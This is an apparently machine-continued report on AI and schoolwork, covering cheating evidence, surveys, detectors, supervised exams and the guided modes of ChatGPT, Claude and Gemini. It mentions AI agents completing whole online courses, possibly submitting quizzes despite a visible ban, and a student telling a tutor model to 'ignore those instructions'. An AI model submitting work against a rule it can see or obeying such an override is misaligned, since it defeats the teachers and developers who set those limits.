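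Rismanchian and colleagues could not see whether anyone used AI. They also could not check whether students who copied practice answers later failed questions, because study times and placement results come from different groups of students. Placement scores also reflect what people learned at school years earlier. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would make students faster only on problems that are easy to paste, mostly among older students, and only when nobody is watching.

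The records don't show whether students copy to get credit without working, which is the claim at issue, or because they are stuck or believe that reading a solution is a good way to study. The comparison will also get harder to repeat, since newer AI systems can read a screenshot and operate a browser. Once students use AI for graph problems too, the gap between word problems and graph problems will understate how much they copy.

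Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for a similar pattern among people who care a great deal about their skill. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and enter contests that give them a rating, as in chess, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI either, so he scored users' practice records for patterns that pasting in generated code would produce. Users scored higher if they solved more problems at the first attempt, needed fewer attempts overall, and less often resubmitted within half an hour of a mistake.

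Yao then split the users by whether they had reached the finals of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Among the 5,283 who had not, users who scored one standard deviation higher tended to gain about 18 fewer rating points, a modest difference given that users gained 300 points on average. Among the 1,407 finalists, there was no clear link. Finalists who had taken up competitive programming since AI coding tools appeared tended to have better team results at one of the contests if they had shifted more towards AI-style practice, but this finding rests on 80 results and is only borderline significant (p = 0.055).

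Yao's explanation is that some people use AI instead of practising and others use it to practise better, and that qualifying rounds without AI let only the second group through. Contestants may practise harder because they know they must eventually perform without AI, or the contest may just select people who would have practised anyway. Yao's data fit both possibilities. The difference matters a lot to schools, because a supervised exam would get more pupils to practise in the first case but would only show which pupils had practised in the second.

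The results may also fit neither explanation. The difference between finalists and other users is barely significant (p = 0.048) and depends on which inactive users the analysis excludes. Under the loosest exclusion rule, a higher score goes with smaller gains among finalists too. The change in practice style does not closely match the release dates of ChatGPT or the earlier coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and it is largest on problems that AI handles badly. This evidence is much weaker than the ALEKS comparison.

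### Do students still see a point in the skill?

The evidence on whether students lose interest in skills that AI has comes mostly from what they tell researchers, and most do not seem to have given up on thinking for themselves. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17, who chose the three skills they thought would matter most to them as adults. Half chose checking facts and thinking critically, 48% chose reading and understanding complex information, and only 21% chose using AI tools effectively. Clear writing got 27%, but we can't tell from a single survey whether it would have ranked higher before ChatGPT.

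Many students also worry that AI harms their ability to think and learn. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) describes surveys by the research organisation RAND. Between February and December 2025, the share of students concerned that AI harms their critical thinking rose from 48% to 68% in middle school and from 55% to 65% in high school. The share was lower in a College Board survey reported by Education Week (2025), in which 45% of students worried that AI could erode skills such as memory or learning. As RAND's Heather Schwartz points out, students' belief that AI harms their critical thinking does not prove that it does.

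Students are using AI more despite their worries about it. From May to December 2025, the share using it for homework rose from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 60% in high school. Female students were much more likely than male students to say that AI harms critical thinking (75% against 59%), yet eSchool News (2026) reports that they were just as likely to use it. In the Common Sense Media survey, 39% of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork felt they were missing out on learning, and 25% said they sometimes used its answers unchanged.

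This is less contradictory than it looks. The pupil in the invented example values the skill at 3 throughout, but she copies anyway because 3 is less than 5. Telling pupils that thinking matters may therefore achieve little if they already agree.

Interviews suggest the same. *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (Tran, Harper and Price, 2026) reports interviews with 13 engineering students taking a compulsory programming course in late 2025. Nearly all said they preferred to learn through effort but that AI tempted them to take shortcuts. Some set themselves limits, while others used AI in ways that went against their own values. Some also questioned whether programming would be useful to them at all when AI can write the code, which is exactly the third claim. But these students were volunteers training to be engineers, not programmers, and the interviewer had just shown them a one-minute video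 of AI writing programs. With only 13 students, the study can show how such doubts arise but not how common they are.

Some students have already acted on their expectations about AI. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 42% of American students on bachelor's degrees and 56% of those on two-year associate degrees had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their main subject because of AI. Across both groups, 16% said they had already changed. The October 2025 survey drew on people who had signed up to an online panel, so the exact percentages may be off. Changing subject also doesn't show that students are giving up, since someone who leaves programming for nursing may work harder than before.

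Such students may be right about the job market. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) finds that in the occupations most exposed to AI, the extra pay that goes with more schooling fell after ChatGPT's release. The extra pay for experience rose for people early in their careers and fell for those further on. The suggested reason is that AI supplies knowledge that people can write down and teach, which makes judgement learned through practice more valuable. If so, a student who sees less point in practising has drawn the wrong lesson. The paper stresses that these are short-run changes in pay, not a forecast of what education will be worth later.

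Other evidence suggests that AI can make study more appealing. In the Middlebury trial, Contractor and Reyes found that students with access to AI rated their enjoyment of the task 11% higher than students without it. *Not Just Answers* (2026) compared college students surveyed in 2023 and 2025 and found that the later group reported more motivation, both from interest in the work and from outside rewards. The two groups were different students, and the product they were asked about had improved between the surveys, so the change may have little to do with how AI affects any one person. beSpacific's *How AI Is Changing Not ‘Killing’ College* quotes a 2025 survey by Inside Higher Ed in which relatively few students thought generative AI had made college less valuable.

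The surveys offer some evidence that students value skills that AI has but still take the answer from it, and little evidence that most students have stopped valuing those skills.

### What a supervised exam changes

The hypothetical pupil copies because her grade no longer depends on her work. Suppose the teacher bases half the grade on an exam she takes without an assistant, and that she gets full credit on it if she has worked and none if she has copied.

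| Where the grade comes from | Value to her of copying | Value to her of working |
|---|---|---|
| Homework only | 6 | 6 + 3 − 5 = 4 |
| Half homework, half exam | 3 | 4 |
| Exam only | 0 | 4 |

Working is worth 4 to the student whatever the teacher does, but the exam makes copying less attractive. Once the exam carries more than a third of the grade, copying is worth less than 4, and she does better to work.

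How much of the grade must depend on the exam also varies with the other numbers. If she comes to value the skill at 1 instead of 3, working is worth only 2, and the exam must count for more than two thirds of the grade to make working better than copying. The same is true if the effort comes to feel like 7 instead of 5. Confidence matters too, because an exam that motivates a confident pupil may do nothing for one who expects to fail. Suppose the exam counts for half the grade, but she expects only a 50% chance of passing if she works. Working is then worth 3 for the homework, 1.5 for the exam and 3 for the skill, minus 5 for the effort, which makes 2.5, while copying is worth 3.

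These sums assume that tonight the pupil thinks ahead to the exam. Davies (2026), in *Course design in the age of AI*, models a student who does not think ahead. He cares about his output and the effort it takes, but not about the skill he builds. In the simplest kind of task, one unit of effort produces one unit of output. His payoff from working is πx − x²/2, where x is his effort and π is how much he values each unit of output. He does best by choosing x = π, which gives him π²/2. If he hands the task to an AI that produces y, he gets πy without any effort, so he works only if y is no more than π/2.

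Suppose π is 4. A student who does the task himself produces 4 units and is left with a payoff of 8. An AI that produces only 3 units gives him a payoff of 12, so he hands over the task even though he would have done it better. In this model, a student stops practising whenever the assistant is more than half as good as he is.

The teacher in the model can't ban AI or change the grading, but she can change the tasks. Without AI, she would start with tasks that mainly take effort, such as applying a given rule many times, and gradually move to tasks where the student has to work out which method to use. With AI, she must have the student make some of those choices earlier, because a student with some skill gets more out of doing such tasks himself. He then learns something, but less than he would if AI did not exist. The loss grows as AI improves and is smaller for students who start with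 more skill.

Davies also considers an assistant that makes the student's own effort more productive. As it improves, students with high skill learn faster because they use it to get more from their effort, while students with low skill learn more slowly because they use it to avoid effort. This could help explain why the trials disagree, although the result comes from a theoretical model rather than from observing real students. Contractor and Reyes use a similar idea to model their own trial. In the model, using AI as a tutor makes reading and searching more rewarding, but when AI writes the essay, the student's own work no longer improves it, so the student puts less effort into everything.

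*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a model in which even people who think ahead put in less effort as AI gives them more help. At low skill, they still put in more effort than people who consider only the present.

An exam also has to detect whether people understand, and its result has to matter. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models researchers applying for jobs, who can either study their field in depth or use AI to turn out papers quickly. Recruiters see each applicant's list of papers and the result of an interview that tests understanding. Everyone who understands the field passes, and those who don't are caught with probability τ. If recruiters hire only applicants who have many papers and pass the interview, deep study is worthwhile for the most able applicants when τW is at least δ, where W is the value of the job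 and δ is the net extra burden of deep study. With the pupil's numbers, W is 6 and δ is 5 − 3 = 2, so the interview would have to catch at least one in three of those who don't understand the field.

In the same model, even an accurate interview gives nobody a reason to study in depth if recruiters value papers enough to hire on those alone. A school would make the same mistake if it held a supervised exam but let homework marks decide the grade. Low effort can also perpetuate itself. If nobody studies in depth, recruiters assume that anyone who passes the interview was lucky and hire no one, so an applicant who did the work would get nothing for the effort.

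## Separating permitted help from cheating

In a supervised exam, everyone knows the rule about assistants and an invigilator enforces it, but homework has no invigilator and often no clear rule. Suppose Ana and Ben ask ChatGPT the same question about the bus fare and get the same reply, ending in 1,708 cents. Ana's teacher set the problem as practice and told the class to check their answers however they liked. Ben's teacher will grade it and has banned assistants. Even though their chats are identical, Ana has had honest help, while Ben cheats if he hands the answer in.

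A teacher's rule separates permitted help from cheating, and the assistant usually can't see that rule. It may be on a course page, in a syllabus or in something the teacher said in class. It may also cover only one piece of work, since a lecturer can allow AI for finding sources in one essay and forbid it altogether in the next.

Students are also often unclear about how they may use AI in assessed work, according to the Office for Students, England's higher-education regulator, whose *Making AI work for students* (2026) draws on conversations with over 300 students and staff. Some students know less about the rules than others. Wonkhe (2026), a website about British universities, found that students who were the first in their family to go to university were 17 percentage points more likely to agree that success depends on things nobody tells you.

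Even a clear rule may forbid help that teaches. Çelik (2026), in *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, objects to sorting all AI use into permitted use and cheating because, for people writing in a second language, what matters is whether they learn. A blanket ban would forbid a student from asking an AI why a sentence needs "the", even though this is a way to learn English.

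### What an assistant can tell from the chat

A pasted exam paper is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks, because pupils revise from past papers and teachers paste papers in to write mark schemes. The paper looks the same whether it is pasted the week before the exam or during it. Someone who is cheating can also leave out the heading and type only a single question.

A deadline doesn't show that AI is banned, since professionals such as accountants have deadlines too. Even a student who says "this is graded and due at midnight" may be allowed to use AI, because some universities now set assessments in which students are supposed to use it.

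An assistant can't rely on seeing the course policy that would settle whether its help is allowed. Students who plan to break a rule have no reason to paste it into the chat, and those who do paste it often want to know what they may do. An assistant that refuses whenever it sees a ban will therefore mostly refuse honest people. It also can't check a user's claim that the teacher has allowed everything.

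Someone using a school account probably belongs to a school. But teachers have these accounts too, and a university may have bought them for students to use in coursework. A student who finds the school account too strict can open a personal one on a phone.

These clues are better evidence of studying than of cheating. A company can reasonably use them to decide how to help, since a hint may serve Ana as well as Ben, but it will often be wrong if it uses them to accuse people.

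### How many students cheat with AI

Published figures for students' AI use and cheating range from under 1% to 94%, mainly because some cover any use of AI, some cover use against the rules, and others cover only cases a university has proved.

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 94% of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates polled in December 2025 had used generative AI in some way to help with assessed work. The most common use was having a concept explained (61%). Another survey, of more than 6,000 students at seven British universities, found much lower use, with 32% not using AI for their studies at all (Times Higher Education, *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*, 2026). The two surveys asked different questions, and Stephenson and Armstrong counted even searching the internet with AI.

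Students may also under-report their own use. In a survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates described by The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI, but 90% believed the average student did.

Pasting in AI text comes closer to cheating. In the December 2025 poll, 12% of students had at some point put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in the 2024 edition. YouGov found that 15% of British students had used AI to create all or part of a piece of graded work, though some may have had permission. Students disagree about what is acceptable. Of those polled by Stephenson and Armstrong, 15% thought pasting in AI text was fine, and only 58% thought the same of having AI explain a concept.

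Asking directly about forbidden use gives lower numbers. Of the AI users in the seven-university survey, 67% said they would not use AI on an assessment if told not to, and 5.2% of habitual users admitted using it always or most of the time when they knew they weren't allowed to. The other students fall somewhere in between, so neither figure is a cheating rate. *The largest study of AI use by undergrads is in* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that at least 9% of AI users at a group of US research universities said they had cheated with it. The share was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. That survey dates from spring 2024, and Igor Chirikov, the Berkeley researcher behind it, told Kapoor that it already feels very dated.

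People lie about cheating, so some researchers use a list experiment, which lets students answer without revealing whether they cheated. Half the students see a list of, for example, four harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus "I cheated with AI". Each student reports only how many of the statements are true. If the average is 2.00 for the short list and 2.22 for the long one, about 22% of students have cheated with AI.

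Newton, of Swansea University, estimated that share for British students in 2023/24 with a modified version of this method. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates and found that many hid their cheating when asked directly. *Research*, an article in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet, gives the figures as 9.6% by direct question and 23.7% by list. One weakness of the method is that the answer depends on what each student counts as cheating. Almost all the students in Newton's study were confident they understood their university's policy, yet what they reported doing with AI was not always clearly against the rules.

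| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and Armstrong | UK undergraduates who had used AI for assessed work | 94% |
| YouGov | UK students who had put AI-made material into graded work | 15% |
| Stephenson and Armstrong | UK undergraduates who had pasted AI text into assessed work | 12% |
| Newton | UK students who had cheated in 2023/24, asked indirectly | 22% |
| Kapoor | US undergraduates using AI who said they had cheated with it | at least 9% |
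| Times Higher Education | Habitual UK users who mostly or always ignore a ban | 5.2% |

Proven cases are far rarer. In 2025, The Guardian used freedom of information requests to British universities to count almost 7,000 proven cases of AI cheating in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students. If this figure and Newton's estimate for the same year were both right, universities proved about one case for every 43 students who cheated. The true ratio could be quite different, because the two figures come from different groups of students, but the gap is too large to judge how common cheating is from case counts.

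Tobias (2026), in *No AI-related misconduct referrals since 2023/24*, reports that nobody had referred an AI case to Durham University's Senate Discipline Committee since that academic year. This figure could miss cheating because it covers only cases that reached that committee, and the Office for Students finds that universities usually can't establish conclusively whether a student followed their AI policy.

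Cheating was common before chatbots. Lee, Pope and colleagues at Stanford surveyed American high-school students before and after ChatGPT's release. They found that 60% to 70% had long admitted to some form of cheating in the previous month, and that the share did not rise in 2023. They counted minor offences such as copying a friend's homework, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the table. The Guardian also found that proven cases of older kinds of plagiarism were falling as AI cases rose, so some students may simply have switched methods. But ChatGPT was only months old in 2023, and the share of British undergraduates who paste in AI text has quadrupled in two years, so the Stanford finding that cheating had not risen may well be out of date.

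### Agents that take the course

To cheat with a chatbot, a student has to copy the question into the chat and paste the answer back. An agent, an AI system that operates software by itself, removes that work. Once the student logs in to the course site and tells the agent to finish the module, it can open each page, answer the quiz, post in the discussion forum and upload the essay.

*智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家 of an August 2026 New York Times story, describes American students who hand entire online courses over to AI agents and spend the time on their phones or playing games. By November, a product could complete and submit college homework automatically, according to The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026). Nobody seems to have measured how many students use AI this way.

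AI agents do more damage to online courses than the number of cheats might suggest, because they can produce the log-ins, time spent on a page and forum posts that teachers have long treated as signs that a student is taking part. They can also complete exercises that were hard to paste into a chatbot. A course with no supervised assessment may have no evidence left that a student took part.

Course platforms can do little to stop this, because an agent running in a student's own browser uses the student's account, computer and internet connection. Platforms can look for inhuman speed, but the agent's makers can slow it down.

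AI companies' responses have been mixed. The Washington Post reported that in September 2025 Google was testing a "homework help" button in Chrome that appeared on course pages, and that it paused the test after teachers complained. Several companies offer guided modes, but a student who wants AI to do the whole course has no reason to switch one on. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes big technology companies and small start-ups using social media to promote tools for tricking teachers and AI detectors.

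### Detection software and false accusations

Older plagiarism checkers find the text that a student copied. An AI detector has no original to find, so it uses patterns in the writing to estimate the likelihood that a model produced it. Goldbach, who spent ten years building plagiarism checkers, argues in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that this difference makes detector results inadequate as evidence in a disciplinary hearing. A matching sentence with a publication date is proof, but a detector gives only a number that nobody can explain.

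The number can also be badly wrong. Goldbach cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. Newer detectors may do better, but the Office for Students still concluded in 2026 that detection tools don't identify AI use reliably.

Even a very accurate detector wrongly flags a fair number of honest students. In an invented example, students used AI to write 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 80 of those but also flags 1% of the other 900. Of the 89 essays it flags, 9 were written without AI, so about one accusation in ten is false. If these errors occur at random, an honest student who submits 30 essays over a degree has a 26% chance of at least one false flag.

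Now suppose the cheats run their essays through a humaniser, a program that rewrites AI text to get past detectors, and the detector catches only 20 of them. It still flags the same 9 honest essays, so nearly one in three of the 29 essays it flags are honest. Better evasion therefore makes each accusation less trustworthy. Evasion does seem to be improving. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, reports that humanisers now beat the detectors.

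The risk of being accused of cheating harms honest students even if no one accuses them. In the poll by Stephenson and Armstrong, 42% of students said this risk made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. One student described avoiding certain words in essays in case they set off the detection software.

Universities have started to give up on AI detectors. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes the trend in the United States. In Britain, Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in not renewing their contracts with Turnitin, the best-known plagiarism checker, according to Times Higher Education's *More universities end Turnitin contracts as concerns mount* (2026). The British decisions are limited evidence against detectors, because the universities may have left over student data or cost. In Times Higher Education's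 *Turnitin chief* (2026), the company's head, Chris Caren, admits that Turnitin explained changes to its use of student data poorly, but says some universities are using this as an excuse to save money. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but British universities are short of money.

Without reliable detection software, universities depend on what students tell them. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) covers the misconduct procedures of all 140 British universities and finds that these procedures increasingly rely on declarations, interviews and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. An honest student whose essay gets a high detector score has little evidence beyond her word if she has no record of how she wrote it.

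### Supervised exams, interviews and drafts

Supervision is the remedy with the best evidence. In the ALEKS data, the signs of copying disappeared when students were supervised. The Office for Students concludes that assessments designed to keep AI out will often be the most effective. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that institutions whose assessments fall short could face sanctions.

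At Brown University, the economist Roberto Serrano suspected that most of his students had used AI on an unsupervised take-home midterm, according to TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams*. *College Professor's Clever AI Trap Uncovers Rampant Cheating* (Stauffer, 2026) reports that the average mark was 96, compared with between 65 and 80 in earlier years, and that 40 students got a perfect score. It is hard to explain such a large jump by a stronger group of students. But the marks don't show which of the 40 cheated, so they are a good reason to change the exam but not to punish any particular student.

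A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that AI can complete almost all of the university's written undergraduate assignments (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*). A university therefore can't fix the problem by replacing a few weak assignments. The committee wants lecturers to be able to change their courses without a year of committee reviews.

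A three-hour supervised exam can test whether someone can work out a fare or explain a theory, but not whether they can plan a dissertation or improve a program over several weeks. If exams replace all such extended work, students will cheat less, but they will also learn less about how to do long projects. Using software to supervise exams at home brings other difficulties, and Constantin (2026) notes in *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* that European law treats exam-monitoring software as high-risk.

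Universities can keep long assignments if they interview students about them. An examiner asks the student why she chose a method or what would change if an assumption failed, which is hard to answer about an essay she hasn't read. The main drawback is time, since 15-minute interviews with 200 students take 50 hours per assignment. An interview also tests composure and spoken English, so it could disadvantage the same second-language students that AI detectors do. British universities already use interviews to investigate suspected cheating. Interviewing everyone would be fairer because being invited would not imply suspicion, but there is little evidence on how well a short interview separates students who did the work from those who studied an AI's version beforehand.

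Goldbach wants universities to grade the drafts and the way a student develops and defends the work, as well as the final paper. An honest student then has evidence of her work if anyone doubts her. Keystroke records are already failing as proof against cheating. Constantin reports that students can use autotypers, which type out a finished text as if a person were writing it. Drafts are more useful when a teacher comments on them and the student has to respond, although an AI agent could do much of that for the student too. They are most useful as material for an interview with the student.

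### Dropping homework, banning AI and switching it off

Some teachers have stopped grading or setting homework. The 74's *The end of homework?* (2026) describes Al Rabanera, a maths teacher in California who no longer sends home problems that students can paste into a chatbot. His students do poster projects and design challenges in class, study interest rates by working out how to buy a car, and write word problems about things they like.

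If homework earns no marks, Ben has no reason to cheat on it, but he may also have no reason to do it unless he is thinking ahead to an exam. Practice in class avoids this problem but takes up lesson time. No trial since chatbots became available has compared graded homework, ungraded homework and no homework, so a school that changes its policy should check its own exam results afterwards.

In September 2026, Education Week reported wider restrictions in the two largest American school districts. New York City had announced a ban on students using generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. It is too early to know the results. A district can control its own accounts and computers, but not students' phones at home, where most homework is done. The Berkeley survey's researchers caution that bans won't stop cheating and may even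 do harm. But two thirds of the British AI users said they would obey a ban on using AI in a particular assessment. Some of them surely wouldn't, but a clear rule probably does change what many students do, and it shows honest students what is allowed.

In June 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, had disabled the feature that answers questions from photographs for all users during the hours of the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, for which more than 13 million students had registered. This was practical because the whole country sits the exam on the same few days, so the companies knew when a photographed question was suspicious, and everyone else lost the feature for only a few hours. The shutdown added to existing safeguards, since the exam halls already had invigilators and a ban on phones, and its own effect on cheating is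 unknown. Homework has no national timetable, so a company that wanted to block answers whenever any pupil had homework would have to block them all the time.

### Who is responsible?

The argument for blaming students who cheat is that they chose to. Ben knew the rule and broke it, while others in his class had the same app and didn't. Naked Capitalism's *Many College Students Already Have Well‑Formed Cheating Habits* (2026) argues that those habits, not AI, are the real problem. Blaming technology for cheating also insults the students who did their own work, some of whom told Stephenson and Armstrong that they resented classmates who got higher marks with AI. This argument is convincing where the rule was clear, but where students had to guess it, which the Office for Students says is common, blaming them mostly punishes them for guessing wrong.

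Only institutions can set the tasks, write the rules and decide what a grade depends on. In *Colleges Created the AI Cheating Problem*, written for an American group that campaigns for changes in higher education, Pomerantz (2026) argues that universities can't solve the problem without confronting the incentives and cultures that encourage it. Chirikov's later analysis of more than 500,000 course enrolments at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025, as described by Gizmodo, gives this some support. It links AI to higher grades without matching gains in learning, and identifies unsupervised essays and take-home work as the tasks where AI can most easily replace the student. A university that keeps awarding marks for work it knows AI can do is partly responsible for what those marks are worth. Its best defence is that many universities can't afford supervision and interviews.

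AI companies can reply that they don't know the rules, which is a good defence for an ordinary chat. ChatGPT can't tell Ana from Ben, and refusing both would deny help to Ana and many accountants in order to stop Ben, who could use another assistant anyway. A company that advertises its product as a way to fool teachers can't use this defence, because it knows what its customers want. The defence is also weaker for agents. A chatbot sees only what the student pastes, but an agent has to open the course site to do the work, and may find the lecturer's ban on AI on the same page as the quiz. If the agent reads the ban and submits the quiz anyway, the company can't claim that it had no way to see the rule.

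## Setting the default and who may change it

An assistant that can't see the teacher's rule still has to reply to the bus problem. Its maker must therefore choose a default, which is what the assistant does without other instructions, and decide who may change it. There are five main options.

| Setting | First reply to the bus problem | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | The full solution | The user, by asking for a hint |
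| Optional guided mode | The full solution, unless the learner has switched the mode on | The learner |
| Guided default | A question about the first distance | The learner, by switching it off |
| Locked guided mode | A question about the first distance | The school |
| Inference | Whichever the assistant thinks the person wants | The user, by saying what they want |

For most adults, the assistant should give answers by default. If it started in guided mode, the accountant would just have to switch that off. The retired man who reads solutions every evening and still can't do the bus problem would be better off with an optional guided mode, but he has no teacher to tell him it exists. An assistant that inferred he wants to learn could offer him a problem to try, though it might sometimes offer the accountant one too. Locking adults into guided mode makes sense only when someone else has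 a stake in their skill, such as an employer training new programmers, and even then not on the day a program is due.

University students are adults too, but they have signed up to learn, and many use one assistant for coursework and everything else. Ordinary answers don't always hurt their learning, since the Middlebury students learned more with plain ChatGPT. But Tran, Harper and Price found that even students who want to learn through effort can be tempted to take shortcuts. An optional guided mode helps them only if they remember to use it. With a guided default, they would at least have to choose each shortcut. A university-wide lock seems too blunt because the rules differ between assignments. Letting the assistant infer when to guide has the same problem, because it doesn't have access to those rules.

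The case for giving answers on demand is weakest for children, because a teacher has usually set the task as practice, and children may not notice that they learn less when they are given the answer. The pupils in the Turkish trial didn't notice. If a guided mode is optional, it will probably attract mainly pupils who would have done the work anyway. Making it the default reaches the others, but only until they find out how to turn it off. Defaults work well for pension saving because people hardly notice them, whereas a pupil who wanted an answer and got a question notices at once. Locking the guided mode on makes it harder to avoid, at least on the school's accounts, though a pupil can open another app. A lock can also do harm, because a child who is stuck at nine in the evening, with nobody at home who can help, may need more than another question.

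### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer guidance

Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) reported at the launch of study mode, ChatGPT's guided mode, that users could switch it on and off during a conversation and that OpenAI planned eventually to train the behaviour into its main models. More than a year later, it is still a separate mode. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, web users turn it on by typing "@study" or picking Study from a menu, and turn it off by deleting the Study icon from the message box. It works on every plan. OpenAI warns that it may sometimes give a direct answer.

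In some workspaces on ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, an administrator can require study mode, and the selector then disappears. The requirement doesn't apply in Projects, which are folders of chats with their own files and instructions, or in custom GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. A student could open a Project and ask for the answer there. According to OpenAI's *K-12 Workspace Settings*, the company plans to retire custom GPTs on 11 December 2026, which would remove one of these two exceptions.

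Since July 2026, parents have been able to make study mode the default for a teenager whose account is linked to theirs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. They can also schedule "study hours", during which new chats start in study mode. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists both settings as off by default, although OpenAI's page on study mode says study hours replace the older setting. The teenager can't change these settings while the accounts are linked, but can unlink them at any time, and OpenAI then notifies the parent.

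OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) announced a system that automatically moves people to a version for teenagers if they give an age of 13 to 17 or the software estimates that they are under 18. Adults whom the software misjudges can verify their age. Although the move is automatic, OpenAI leaves a parent or school to decide whether to make study mode the teenager's default.

Anthropic first offered Claude's learning mode to universities in April 2025, then to everyone that August. Tom's Guide's *Claude’s new ‘learning modes’ take on ChatGPT’s Study Mode* described a preset called Learning in the conversation style menu, and AlternativeTo's *Claude’s learning mode is now available to all users* reported that users could switch it on or off at any time. Both articles describe the launch, so the menu may have changed. A student can also set up a tutor for a whole course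 in a Claude Project. Northeastern University's *Using Claude Learning Mode to Study* recommends this for a semester of calculus, and plain Claude chat for quick questions that need a direct answer.

In the Gemini app, users turn on Google's guided mode, Guided Learning, by selecting it below the text box before typing a question, according to Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*. In August 2026, Google made Gemini available to American pupils of all ages. Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, describes schools struggling to decide whether to allow it. In November, Google announced that it would reverse this default, keeping Gemini and Search off for school pupils' accounts until an administrator switched each one on. Google will give schools the timing in the coming months, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google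 will switch off Gemini for school students unless schools opt in*, so the change may not have happened yet.

Google is also adding Guided Learning to products pupils already use. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced it for Search and for Google Classroom, which many teachers use to set and collect work. *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (Meltzer, 2026) reports that Guided Learning will be the default chatbot in Classroom and that teachers can read the chats.

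Search is the weak point. In July, Education Week reported that Google's search AI did testers' homework without the resistance they sometimes met in other Gemini apps. Google planned to start testing Guided Learning in Search at some American schools in November. But schools can't remove AI from Search completely, so a school that wants no AI has to give up Search too. Schools will soon have to decide, as Jiang (2026) notes in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*.

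### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies also publish general rules for how their models should behave when no special mode is on. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, then instructions from the developer who built the product, then the user's.

OpenAI illustrated this with a maths tutor in the first version of the document, in 2024. The developer has told the model to give hints and not to solve the problem outright, but the student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the model to offer to work through the problem with the student and ask about the first step. A developer can therefore require guidance that the student can't override. In an ordinary chat, no developer has asked for hints, so a user who wants the answer will normally get it.

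Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) addresses reliance more directly, saying that Claude should be very helpful but should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would approve of it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude is bad for them.

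This test works well for the retired man, provided he mentions that he is trying to learn. It helps less with Ben, who says nothing about himself and is happy to copy the fare tonight, though he may regret it in June. Anthropic leaves such cases to Claude's judgement, so the result depends on how well Claude guesses.

### What happens when the assistant guesses wrong

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 300 come from people who want to learn. A classifier, a program that sorts requests into types, correctly flags 80% of the 300 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 700. The assistant then guides 240 people who want to learn and 70 who don't, and gives ready answers to the remaining 60 who want to learn.

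Guessing makes 130 mistakes, compared with 300 for always answering and 700 for always guiding. But the two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. Let m be the harm from giving a ready answer to someone who wanted to learn, and w the harm from guiding someone who only wanted a result. The total harm is 60m + 70w for guessing, 300m for always answering and 700w for always guiding. Guessing is better than always answering if w is less than about 3.4 times m, and better than always guiding if m is less than 10.5 times w.

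A button labelled "just show me the answer" makes w very small, because someone who gets an unwanted hint loses only a few seconds. Without it, the 70 people may have to argue with the assistant or give up. Even small delays add up for people who use an assistant all day. If the errors fall at random, an accountant who makes 20 requests a day will get about two unwanted hints.

The same classifier can also be a good choice in one product and a poor one in another. The next table applies it to three products and counts both kinds of mistake equally.

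| Product | Requests from people who want to learn | Mistakes if it guesses | Mistakes if it always answers | Mistakes if it always guides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 50 of 1,000 | 105 | 50 | 950 |
| General assistant | 300 of 1,000 | 130 | 300 | 700 |
| School tutor | 900 of 1,000 | 190 | 900 | 100 |

In the office, about 70% of the people who got hints would not have wanted them, so it is better to give everyone answers. In the school, the classifier would give ready answers to 180 pupils who wanted to learn, so it is better to guide everyone. Guessing what each user wants is most useful in a product with a real mixture of users.

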